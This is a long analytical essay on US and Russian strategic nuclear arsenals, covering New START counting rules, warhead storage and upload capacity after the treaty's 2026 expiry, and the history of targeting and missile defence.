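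American officials told Kristensen that they had wanted to count the weapons in the bunkers at the bases instead, but that Russia refused to let inspectors in. He thought this did not explain the choice to count one weapon per bomber. If the number had to be arbitrary, the negotiators could have used ten, as START I had for American bombers with cruise missiles. Ten would have been much closer to his 2010 estimates, giving 600 American bomber weapons compared with an estimated 510, and 800 Russian ones compared with an estimated 940.

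Kristensen also worried that the two countries might use the bomber counting rule to deploy more missile warheads, which the rule was meant to discourage. If the rule left several hundred of a country's bomber weapons uncounted, the country could deploy that many more warheads on missiles and stay within the treaty limit.

The first official figures, for February 2011, showed a much smaller gap than his example had. The United States declared 1,800 warheads and 882 deployed missiles and bombers. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, noted that 144 of the 882 were bombers, and that more than half of those had no nuclear mission and counted only because they still had some of the equipment. Subtracting the bombers left about 1,650 warheads on missiles, and he estimated that another 300 or fewer were at bomber bases. The actual total was therefore about 1,950, close to the State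 Department's figure for December 2009 and only about 150 more than the treaty counted.

Russia declared 1,537 warheads, including 76 bombers counted as one warhead each, which left 1,461 on missiles. That was about 200 fewer than the 2010 example implies, partly because Russia was retiring old missiles and partly because the estimate had been too high. Kristensen also judged that most Russian bomber weapons were probably in central storage (*New Article: Russian Nuclear Forces, 2011*, 2011). If so, they were not deployed in the usual sense, and the 2,600 in his example was too high as a count of deployed warheads. The current estimate is that Russia keeps about 200 warheads at its bomber bases. If that was also true in 2011, the treaty left about 120 of them uncounted.

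The 2010 example correctly describes how the rule works but overstates its effect several times over. The rule probably left out fewer than 300 deployed warheads across the two countries combined.

The counting rule still flattered the White House's 30 per cent. Suppose the United States had filled its limit exactly, with 60 bombers and 1,490 warheads on missiles:

| | With 300 weapons at bomber bases | With 510 |
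|---|---|---|
| Real total (1,490 plus the bomber weapons) | 1,790 | 2,000 |
| Cut from SORT's 2,200 | 19% | 9% |
| Part of the announced cut of 650 due to the rule | 240 | 450 |

Between about a third and two-thirds of the announced American cut came from the change in counting. Russia, by contrast, had counted no warheads for its bombers under SORT, so counting each bomber as one warhead made the New START limit slightly stricter for Russia than it appeared.

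The White House also said New START's limit was 74 per cent below START I's 6,000. Most of that reduction had already happened. The United States had about 2,200 warheads deployed in July 2009, when the count under START I's formula was still 5,900.

The two countries' actions under New START matter more than the treaty's limits. American deployed strategic warheads fell from about 1,950 in February 2011 to about 1,670 in January 2026, or 14 per cent. Nearly all of the decline was in warheads on missiles, so the United States did not use the bomber discount as Kristensen had feared it would. It also had to cut its deployed missiles and bombers from 882 to no more than 700, and could cover almost half of that reduction by converting the 84 or so bombers that had no nuclear mission.

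New START capped Russia's deployed warheads but did not reduce them. When the treaty took effect, Russia was already below the warhead limit and, with 521 missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700 for those. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, 12 more than its first.

Their own estimate for 2026 is slightly higher. It puts 1,596 warheads on Russian missiles, which with 60 bombers would count as about 1,656, or 106 over the limit. They still think Russia appears to have stayed below it. An outside estimate could easily be wrong by 100, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it shows how much less precise the count became when Russia stopped sending data.

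### The balance between land, sea and air

If the treaties had mainly moved warheads from one force to another, at least one force should have grown or held steady while the others shrank. The table gives estimates from Norris and Cochran for 1990, Kristensen for the United States in 2011, and Kristensen and Korda for January 2026. Russia has never published a breakdown for 2011, so the table uses the 2009 estimate that Ploughshares reproduces.

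| Strategic warheads | Land missiles | Submarines | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Mid-1990 | 2,450 (20%) | 5,024 (42%) | 4,500 (38%) | 11,974 |
| February 2011 | 500 (26%) | 1,152 (59%) | 300 (15%) | 1,952 |
| January 2026 | 400 (24%) | 970 (58%) | 300 (18%) | 1,670 |
| **Soviet Union / Russia** | | | | |
| Mid-1990 | 6,450 (57%) | 3,642 (32%) | 1,228 (11%) | 11,320 |
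| 2009 | 1,355 (49%) | 576 (21%) | 856 (31%) | 2,787 |
| January 2026 | 892 (50%) | 704 (39%) | 200 (11%) | 1,796 |

The bomber figures are not fully comparable. Those for 1990, and for Russia in 2009, include all weapons assigned to bombers, while the others include only weapons at bomber bases. Russia now has about 586 weapons assigned to its bombers, so the apparent fall from 856 to 200 comes mostly from the difference in definition.

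American and Russian land-based, submarine and bomber forces have all shrunk since 1990. Warheads on land-based missiles fell by 84 per cent in the United States and 86 per cent in Russia, and warheads on submarines fell by 81 per cent in both. Weapons assigned to Russian bombers fell by about half, from 1,228 to 586. The American bomber force must have shrunk too, because it had 4,500 weapons in 1990 and the whole American stockpile is now 3,700. American submarines now carry about 4,000 fewer warheads than in 1990, so the treaties did not literally move warheads to sea.

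The treaties did not move weapons onto bombers either, although START I's generous counting rule gave both countries a reason to put them there. Norris and Cochran projected that bombers would carry 46 per cent of American warheads by 1998, up from 38 per cent, but the share at bomber bases in 2011 was 15 per cent. The rule was evidently not enough to make the Air Force buy and arm the aircraft when the B-2 was expensive and the Cold War had ended.

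Submarines' share of the American total rose from 42 per cent to 58 per cent, mostly because so many bomber weapons left the count. The United States already kept most of its missile warheads on submarines before START I, with 67 per cent there in 1990 and 71 per cent now.

In 1990 the United States had 1,000 land-based missiles with an average of almost two and a half warheads each. It now has 400 with one each. Cutting the number of missiles alone would have left about 980 warheads, and reducing each missile to one warhead removed another 580. Submarine missiles went from an average of about nine warheads each to four or five. Putting several warheads on one missile is less of a problem at sea because submarines are so hard to find.

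The share of Russia's missile warheads at sea fell from 36 per cent in 1990 to about 30 per cent in 2009, then rose to 44 per cent in 2026. The rise since 2009 is partly due to growth at sea, where the estimated number of warheads went from 576 to 704, and partly due to a fall of about a third on land. This is the clearest movement from land to sea in the whole period. It happened under a treaty that let each side choose its own mix, when Russia was replacing old submarines with the new Borei class, whose missiles can carry up to six warheads each.

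## Where the withdrawn warheads went and how fast they could return

The United States and Russia together deploy almost 20,000 fewer strategic warheads than in 1990. No SALT or START treaty that took effect required either government to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles. The two countries now store about 2,640 strategic warheads that could go back on missiles and bombers, and they have dismantled most of the other withdrawn warheads.

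### Storage, retirement and dismantlement

A warhead removed from an American missile goes to a depot and stays in the stockpile. Technicians may keep it ready for use or remove its short-lived parts, mainly its tritium, a radioactive gas that makes the explosion more powerful and half of which decays in about twelve years. According to Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Obama administration justified having a reserve as a "technical hedge" against faults in American warheads and missiles, and as a precaution in case relations with other countries became much worse.

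When the armed forces no longer want a warhead, they retire it, and it waits to be dismantled at the Pantex plant in Texas. Workers there separate the explosives from the plutonium core, called the pit. They store the pits on site and send the uranium parts to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pantex holds nearly 20,000 pits and Y-12 perhaps 4,000 secondaries, the second stage of a hydrogen bomb. By that estimate, the United States has more than five times as many stored pits as usable warheads.

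Retired warheads are sometimes reused. Kristensen and Korda think the United States may be keeping about 340 W87 warheads outside the stockpile to use in a new warhead for land-based missiles. The United States is also turning a few old B61-7 bombs into B61-13s, much as it turned the Pershing II's warhead into a bomb. Britain, which these treaties never covered, said in 2010 that it would cut its stockpile to 180 warheads. It still has about 225, some of them retired, and will probably return the retired ones to service.

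A bare pit is much further from use, because workers would have to build a warhead around it. But they would not have to make a new pit, which is difficult. Congress ordered in 2015 that the country be able to make 80 new pits a year by 2030, and Knox reports that officials now admit it will miss that date.

The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that does the work. The pace fell from more than 1,000 a year in the mid-1990s to 184 in 2020 and 69 in 2023. Russia has published no comparable series. The Soviet inventory peaked at about 40,000 warheads in 1986 and Russia's is now about 5,420, so Soviet and Russian workers must have dismantled roughly 35,000, but outsiders have never been able to count them.

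During 2025 the American queue of retired warheads fell from an estimated 1,477 to 1,342 and the Russian one from 1,150 to 1,020. That is 265 warheads, if neither country retired any more during the year. At the same pace, Russia would need about eight years to clear its queue and the United States about ten. The world total fell by only 54, because Kristensen and Korda also added 131 warheads to their estimates of national stockpiles and listed 80 retired French warheads for the first time:

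$$265 - 131 - 80 = 54$$

Without the dismantling, their world total would have risen by 211.

### Three countries send their warheads to Russia

The collapse of the Soviet Union left more than 3,000 strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In May 1992 the three governments agreed to join START I and give up nuclear weapons, but Ukraine wanted compensation. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling and Russia would send back fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

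START I's official count took much longer to reflect the withdrawal, because empty missiles and bombers stayed on it until Ukraine scrapped them or handed them over. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the official figures for July 1998, two years after the last warhead left Ukraine. The association also published the same table for January 2000.

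| Accountable warheads in Ukraine | July 1998 | January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| SS-19 missiles | 54 | 0 |
| SS-24 missiles | 460 | 270 |
| Bear bombers | 200 | 136 |
| Blackjack bombers | 152 | 120 |
| Total | 866 | 526 |
| Warheads actually there | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 460 warheads on SS-24s, for example, comes from multiplying 46 missiles by ten warheads each. By July 1998 Kazakhstan and Belarus had no missiles or bombers left, so their warhead count was already zero.

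Some of the delivery vehicles also went to Russia. Belarus's truck-mounted SS-25s left with their warheads, and Ukraine handed over eight Blackjack and three Bear bombers in 1999 and 2000 to pay its gas debts. Most of the missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan stayed there to be destroyed, so Russia received far more warheads than the missiles and bombers it received could carry.

The transfer of Soviet warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to Russia is the clearest case of warheads being moved, and it left one nuclear-armed state where there might have been four. An April 1992 agreement let Ukraine send observers to the Russian plants that dismantled its warheads, but American inspectors had no such right. Russia's inventory has since fallen so much that Russia must have dismantled either those warheads or a larger number of its own.

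### Warhead uranium as reactor fuel

The fuel for Ukraine depended on a larger deal between the United States and Russia. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads over 20 years, and it later advanced Russia $60 million of the price to help pay for Ukraine's fuel.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapon-grade uranium usually contains over 90 per cent, and most power stations use fuel with no more than 5 per cent. Russian workers cut the metal from warheads into shavings, purified it, converted it into a gas and mixed it with uranium of about 1.5 per cent. Mixing doesn't change the amount of uranium-235, so the mass *m* of weak uranium needed to bring 500 tonnes down to 4.5 per cent comes from:

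$$500 \times 0.90 + m \times 0.015 = (500 + m) \times 0.045$$

This gives 14,250 tonnes of weak uranium and 14,750 tonnes of the mixture. Russia had delivered about 14,400 tonnes of the mixture by the end of 2013. Fuel made from it produced about a tenth of American electricity for much of the delivery period.

The two governments described the 500 tonnes of uranium as coming from 20,000 warheads. They calculated that number from a round figure of 25 kg per warhead instead of counting warheads. American monitors could visit the plants that processed and blended the uranium, but they did not watch Russian workers take warheads apart.

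Even so, this was the most permanent removal of the period, because American reactors have burned the uranium. No arms control treaty required the sale. Russia needed money and earned about $17 billion from it.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of, because mixing it with other plutonium does not make it useless for weapons. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of it. The United States abandoned the plant that was to turn its share into fuel, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

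### How many warheads could go back

Both countries have missiles with room for more warheads, and both have stored warheads to fill some of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as New START expired, estimates how many each force could add. The table lists those estimates alongside Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026. Some of the same researchers produced both sets.

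| Force | Deployed | Stored | Federation's estimate of possible additions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | 300 | 505 | Up to 800 weapons available in all | Days or weeks |
| US submarines | 970 | 925 | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically | Many months |
| US land missiles | 400 | 400 | Up to 400 | Several years |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 386 | Hundreds | Hours or days |
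| Russian submarines | 704 | 224 | 200–300 | Months |
| Russian land missiles | 892 | 200 | About 400 | Several years |

The times for Russia come from Kristensen and colleagues. Bombers are the quickest to reload because many of their weapons are already in bunkers at the bases, and trucks can bring the others from central storage. Submarines have to return to port in turn, and Knox estimates that reloading the whole American fleet would take about six months. Land-based missiles are in hundreds of separate silos, and a crew has to visit each one.

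If the United States deployed all its stored strategic warheads, its deployed total would rise from 1,670 to 3,500, slightly more than double. Russia's would rise from 1,796 to 2,606, an increase of 45 per cent. The Russian figure is less certain. Kristensen and colleagues still quote a 2023 calculation that Russia could add up to 60 per cent. Knox, using estimates from 2025, calculates that it could add 1,114 warheads, or 65 per cent.

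The figures differ mainly because the researchers have since lowered their estimate of Russia's strategic reserve. Their new total of about 2,600 strategic warheads matches the total US Strategic Command published in March 2026, so 45 per cent is probably the better figure. The Federation's estimate of 400 more warheads on Russian land-based missiles looks too high for the same reason. Knox notes that some analysts think Russia could add thousands, because it is secretive and may be able to make new warheads quickly. In 2019 an American intelligence official said that Russia could process thousands of warheads a year, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity.

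### Why a full upload is unlikely

The Federation thinks neither country is likely to load every warhead it can. It halves its estimate for American submarines because a submarine missile fires all its warheads at once, so if every missile carried eight, a president would not have the option of a small strike.

Reopening launch tubes would ease this problem. To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. Congress has provided $62 million to start reopening them, or about $1.1 million for each of the 56 tubes. The Navy could then spread its warheads over more missiles, if it had the missiles. This would not increase the number of warheads, since the missiles the Navy can already deploy have room for nearly all the submarine warheads it owns. The Federation expects opposition within the government and thinks the work could take years.

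The supply of missiles similarly limits what the bombers could add. Technicians made 30 of the Air Force's 76 B-52s unable to use nuclear weapons by removing a switch and a connection box, fitting a plate to block a replacement and capping the wires. The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports that Russia had long complained that the Air Force could easily undo this. But the other 46 aircraft can already carry up to 920 cruise missiles, and the United States has about 500, so it has no extra missiles to put on the 30 if it restores them. Keeping live weapons on aircraft would raise the risk of an accident or a terrorist attack, which is one reason both countries leave them in bunkers.

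To return warheads to its land-based Minuteman missiles, the Air Force would have to find crews and money while it replaces the Minuteman with the Sentinel, a new missile that is already years late. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, says in *Nukes Without Limits*, a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Pentagon does not want anything to compete with the new weapons. Some Minutemen would also need new equipment to release several warheads, and a silo with three warheads would be a more attractive target than a silo with one.

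A full upload would also use up the reserve. If a fault appeared in one type of warhead, the United States would have no spares of another type to replace it. Knox thinks the country would then have to build new warheads and missiles beyond those already planned, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A smaller upload is more plausible. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favours a "modest" one because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that it would help because she expects Russia and China to add warheads too, leaving the United States with the same problem.

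### What each side has done since February 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that either country has added a warhead to a missile since New START expired. This does not rule it out, because Russia has not declared its numbers since September 2022 and satellite images cannot show what is inside a missile.

On the day New START expired, Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were discussing an informal promise to keep its limits for at least six months. The White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later rejected Russia's offer to keep the limits and called the treaty a "bad deal". Kommersant reported in August that Washington was still declining to talk.

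Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, defends the American decision not to extend the treaty. He argues that Russia stopped carrying it out in 2023, so an extension would have bound only the United States. Russia says it will stay within the limits for now.

The United States has made some preparations to redeploy warheads. Congress allowed work on the submarine tubes to begin in March 2026 and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on the Minuteman. According to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the Air Force says it could add those warheads and make the 30 B-52s nuclear-capable again if ordered. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) write in *AFTER NEW START* that Congress has required the bombers to be converted, but The War Zone reports that the law only permits it.

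None of this shows that the work has started. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a US Navy officer, still listed 20 working tubes per submarine in October. Each new Columbia-class submarine will have only 16. Twelve of them will have 192 tubes, compared with 280 now, so the number of American launchers at sea is due to fall even with no treaty in force.

American officials have not said whether they want a larger strategic force. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, left that question open when they described a review of nuclear forces in August. They asked for more "limited options", which probably means more types of tactical weapon. No treaty has ever limited tactical warheads,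 but adding such weapons now would be poor evidence that treaties shift arsenals toward unrestricted weapons, because the limits on strategic weapons had already ended.

A higher estimate does not necessarily mean that more warheads were deployed. Kristensen and Korda raised their figure for deployed Russian warheads from 1,718 to 1,796 during 2025, before New START expired, mainly because they reassessed existing forces.

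Kristensen and colleagues expect to lose confidence in their Russian figures as the last official data get older. Elliott expects the range of governments' estimates to widen too, even though governments have satellites and other sources that private researchers lack. He says commanders who have to plan against the top of a wide range will "probably ask for more stuff".

### Whether a stored warhead counts as removed

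The best reason to count a stored warhead as removed is that nobody can fire it today, so it can play no part in a surprise attack or a launch after a false alarm. Reloading a submarine fleet takes months, during which the other government might notice, protest or begin to reload its own. In the United States, the president also has to order the work and Congress has to fund it. Neither country appears to have reloaded in the first ten months without treaty limits, which suggests that these obstacles matter.

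However, governments plan for what a rival could do as well as what it has done. Liang reports that before New START expired, Gottemoeller warned senators that Russia might "sprint" ahead in reloading. The United States has 1,830 strategic warheads in storage, about three times China's whole stockpile, and a Chinese planner would be unwise to ignore them. Bomber weapons could also return within a single crisis (the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days).

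How many warheads count therefore depends on how long one expects a confrontation to last. Using Kristensen and Korda's estimates, and assuming that each country loaded everything it could, the totals would be:

| Strategic warheads ready | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| At once (on missiles) | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| Within days or weeks (with all bomber weapons) | 2,175 | 2,182 |
| Within months (with full submarines) | 3,100 | 2,406 |
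| Within several years (with full land-based missiles) | 3,500 | 2,606 |

Russia has more warheads on missiles today, but the United States could have about 700 more than Russia within months. An agreement that limits only deployed warheads therefore leaves the United States with the larger reserve, which may be one reason American governments have found such agreements acceptable.

Storage cannot explain most of the fall since 1990, however. If every stored strategic warhead were redeployed, the American force would still be 71 per cent smaller than in 1990 and the Russian force 77 per cent smaller. Even if all retired warheads were strategic and returned too, the reductions would be 60 and 68 per cent.

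## Whether fewer weapons were aimed at cities

Even on the most pessimistic count, the United States and Russia have cut their strategic weapons by more than half since 1990. But no treaty in the series limited what a weapon could be aimed at, so the cuts did not necessarily make their cities safer. It is hard to see how a treaty could have limited targeting. A missile's target is a set of coordinates in a computer, and if a crew changed it, neither a satellite nor an inspector counting warheads would detect the change.

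Specialists call an attack on military forces counterforce and an attack on cities and industry countervalue. The terms describe what a government wants to destroy and are a poor guide to how many people would die.

### How planners choose targets

American planning starts with secret guidance from the president and the defence secretary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then set requirements for how much damage the weapons must do, according to *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, a study by McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Planners work from a list of installations such as silos, airfields, command posts and refineries. They choose an aim point, or "designated ground zero", for each installation or for several that stand close together. Then they decide which type of weapon to use, how many to send and how high they should explode.

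If one warhead has a probability *p* of destroying a target, and each warhead works or fails independently, the chance that *n* warheads destroy it is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If planners want a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, one warhead with a 70 per cent chance is not enough, but two give 91 per cent. Military targets can also become harder to destroy. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) gives the example of a moderately accurate missile that might well destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not after engineers had strengthened the silo to 2,000. A city cannot move or be hardened, so the number of weapons needed to destroy it hardly changes.

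Finally, planners group the targets into options for the president. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, used declassified papers to reconstruct the options for attacking the Soviet Union, China and their allies in 1971. Three of them were pre-emptive, meaning that the United States would fire first because it expected an attack:

| Targets | Weapons | Installations |
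|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| The same, plus nuclear forces in cities and 70 per cent of urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |

The first option used almost two weapons for each installation. Adding the cities took only 700 more weapons, or 17 per cent of the total. One weapon was enough for every six installations in the cities because so many of them were close together. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a similar figure for the plan adopted in 1962, which aimed 18 per cent of its weapons at cities and industry.

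A government with a plan like this could give up five-sixths of its weapons and still carry out the attack on cities. The United States now has about 1,370 warheads on missiles, almost twice the 700 that the urban part of the 1971 plan required, though many of the older weapons were more powerful. The number of today's warheads with aim points in Russian cities is secret, but the treaties certainly did not force it down.

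### Aiming at people and aiming at factories

The most detailed target list ever declassified is a 1956 study by the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force. The National Security Archive's *Key Documents on Nuclear Weapons Policy, 1945-1990*, a collection at George Washington University, includes more than 800 pages of it. The study sets out what the command thought it would need for a war in 1959 and lists more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities, from East Germany to China, giving each a priority.

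The airfields and other "air power" targets came first, because Soviet bombers threatened the United States. The planners wanted to hit them with hydrogen bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tonnes of TNT). The bombs would explode at ground level, which produces far more radioactive fallout. If the war went on, the planners intended to destroy the cities' industry in a second phase, with smaller atomic bombs. Moscow had 179 aim points and Leningrad had 145. The targets in Moscow included railway yards, machine-tool factories and a plant that made penicillin.

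Each city that the study describes in detail also had a target category called "population". The planners were therefore proposing to aim some bombs at the people themselves. The study does not explain why. Burr, who edited the documents, suspects that the category was left over from an older Air Force idea that bombing civilians would break a country's will to fight. The category conflicted with the Air Force's own standards, which accepted civilian deaths in attacks on military targets but ruled out attacking civilians deliberately.

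The study was not a final war plan, and the censors removed the number of weapons assigned to each target, so nobody outside the government can tell how much the population category would have added. The category may have made little difference in Moscow, because the area had 12 airbases, seven Air Force depots and dozens of aircraft, missile and fuel sites, which all counted as air power targets. Hydrogen bombs aimed at these sites would have destroyed much of the city before the second phase began.

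Leitenberg concluded from declassified papers that American plans had been "essentially counterforce in nature" since the early 1950s. That is compatible with the 1956 study, since military targets had priority for weapons and many of them were in or near cities. Either way, the expected deaths were enormous. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon consultant, wrote that the Joint Chiefs gave the Kennedy White House an estimate of 275 million deaths in 1961, although the National Security Archive has not found the document. A White House study from early 1969 estimated that American forces could still kill 90 million Soviet citizens, or 40 per cent of the population, after absorbing a Soviet first strike.

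Far less is known about Soviet and Russian plans, because Moscow has released nothing comparable. Leitenberg judged that until about 1969, and perhaps until 1975, Soviet doctrine called for striking first if war seemed certain, which suggests an emphasis on targeting American forces. But he pointed out that a government does not know its opponent's plan, which is why most comparisons of the two sides only count weapons. In its current published doctrine, Russia promises an attacker "unacceptable damage" but does not name targets. Outsiders can work out what Russian missiles can destroy, but not whether Russia retargeted any of them from silos to cities, or from cities to silos, as its arsenal shrank.

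### McNamara's table

In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, told allies that the main targets in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not its people. By the end of 1963 he had changed his mind, partly because the Air Force was using this policy, known as counterforce, to justify larger budgets. His new standard was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. He used it to decide how many weapons to buy, but the war plan still assigned most weapons to military targets.

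Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked for McNamara, put the requirement at 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. They admitted that this was a judgement, not a calculation. McNamara published estimates of the effects of various attacks in his January 1968 statement to Congress, and Enthoven and Smith printed them in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* The State Department's *Editorial Note* repeats the percentages for 100 and 200 weapons. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

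| One-megaton weapons delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per additional weapon | Additional industry destroyed per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 | 59 points |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 | 13 points |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 | 2 points |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 | 0.25 points |

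The first hundred weapons go to the largest cities, so later ones have to go to smaller towns or places already hit. Industry is more concentrated than people, so industrial damage levels off after fewer weapons than casualties do.

An arsenal cut by three-quarters, from 800 deliverable weapons to 200, would still meet the standard. It would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry instead of 77 per cent. The cut would matter, because deaths would fall from 96 million to 52 million, but no government would regard 52 million deaths as tolerable. McKinzie and colleagues reproduce a table from McNamara's period that shows the same pattern for a Soviet attack on the United States with ten-megaton weapons. With limited protection from fallout, 100 weapons would kill 88 million Americans and 800 would kill 164 million, so eight times the weapons would kill less than twice as many people.

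These estimates are rougher than they look. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. The table published four months later gives 30 per cent of the population and 76 per cent of industry.

Modern warheads are also smaller. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the explosive yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead, with a tenth of a megaton's yield, does about 22 per cent as much damage as a one-megaton weapon:

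$$0.1^{2/3} \approx 0.22$$

If all 970 warheads on American submarines were of that size, they would equal about 210 one-megaton weapons (second row of the table). Some are larger, which raises the total, but an enemy could destroy submarines in port and some missiles would fail. With four-fifths fewer warheads than in 1990, the submarine force could still do damage close to McNamara's standard.

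### Why the ABM Treaty left cities open to attack

A country can also protect its cities by shooting down the missiles aimed at them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty deliberately restricted this. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory or laying the groundwork for such a defence. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States used its site to protect silos in North Dakota, which left its cities without missile defences, and shut it down within months of completing it.

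The treaty's supporters counted this as a benefit. They reasoned that a country with both accurate missiles and good defences might destroy most of its rival's weapons in a first strike and expect to shoot down the few fired in return. Fearing this, the rival would keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice and build more of them. If neither side could protect its cities, neither could gain by striking first. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes the paradox that, under this theory, the "defensive" weapons are the ones aimed at the other country's society.

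In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, McNamara also estimated that countering a missile defence would cost much less than building one. A very large Soviet defence would cost Moscow $25 billion over five years. The United States could preserve its ability to destroy Soviet society for about $3.4 billion over the same period, by putting the multiple-warhead Poseidon missile on 31 submarines and adding decoys and similar devices to its Minuteman missiles. He expected the Soviet Union to respond in a similar way to American defences.

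On that logic, a treaty limiting defences should also have limited the demand for warheads, since the attacker would no longer need extra ones to get through. But the United States, which had developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm a Soviet defence, kept installing them after the treaty ruled out such a defence.

Opponents thought it immoral or foolish for a government to agree not to defend its own people. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" so that the initials would spell MAD. President George W. Bush argued that the Cold War reasoning no longer applied and that the country needed protection from states such as North Korea. He gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

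The United States then installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. They could do little against a full Russian attack, so American cities are nearly as exposed to Russia as they were under the treaty. Russian leaders worry more about the defenses that might follow. In 2018 President Putin presented several new long-range weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal.

McNamara's table shows why defences matter more as arsenals shrink. If 100 interceptors each stopped one warhead, they would save about 5 million of the 96 million people who would otherwise die in an attack with 800 one-megaton weapons. They would save 15 million of 52 million in an attack with 200, and everyone in an attack with 100. A government with only a few hundred warheads therefore has more reason to fear its rival's defences, and to build more warheads if the rival expands them.

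### The 1994 pledge and the promises about civilians

The United States and Russia came closest to limiting targets in Moscow in January 1994, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by 30 May neither country would aim its strategic missiles at the other. The United States removed the wartime targets from some missiles and aimed others at the open ocean.

The pledge made an American missile fired by mistake less likely to land on a Russian city, but it did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. The war plans stayed in the computers, and crews could reload the targets within seconds or minutes, much less time than a missile takes to fly between the two countries. Neither side could check the other's compliance.

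In its June 2013 summary of President Obama's nuclear guidance, the Pentagon said that all plans must follow the law of armed conflict, which requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. It said the United States would not deliberately target civilians, and would keep significant counterforce capabilities rather than rely on threatening cities with a small arsenal. President Biden's 2024 guidance, which the Pentagon summarised that November, kept the requirement to follow the law of armed conflict.

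Some critics say the promise is too weak. The law forbids targeting civilians, but it allows an attack on a command post in the middle of Moscow if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the government planning the attack decides what is excessive. According to the National Security Archive, the United States has also consistently denied that the stricter targeting rules added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 apply to nuclear weapons. In 2016, the American scholars Jeffrey Lewis and Scott Sagan proposed that the United States go further and promise never to use a nuclear weapon against a target that a conventional one could destroy.

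Others object that the promise helps to justify a large arsenal. A plan to destroy Russia's nuclear forces takes many more warheads than a plan to destroy its cities. McKinzie and colleagues made this argument in 2001, well before the Obama guidance. They asked why a country needed thousands of warheads if a small fraction of them could do enough harm to deter anyone, though they did not recommend aiming at cities.

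### How many people a counterforce attack would kill

The case for counterforce as the more humane policy depends on how many civilians it would spare, and estimates vary widely. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger gave the Senate the Pentagon's estimate of deaths from a Soviet attack with a one-megaton warhead for each of the 1,054 American missile silos. The estimate was about 800,000, assuming the population had extensive shelters and used them. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* reports that some senators did not believe him.

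Five years later, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that an attack on the silos would kill 1 to 10 per cent of the American population, or roughly 2 to 22 million people. The lowest figure is for two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, both exploding in the air. The highest is for two three-megaton warheads per silo, with one exploding on the ground, which would produce much more fallout.

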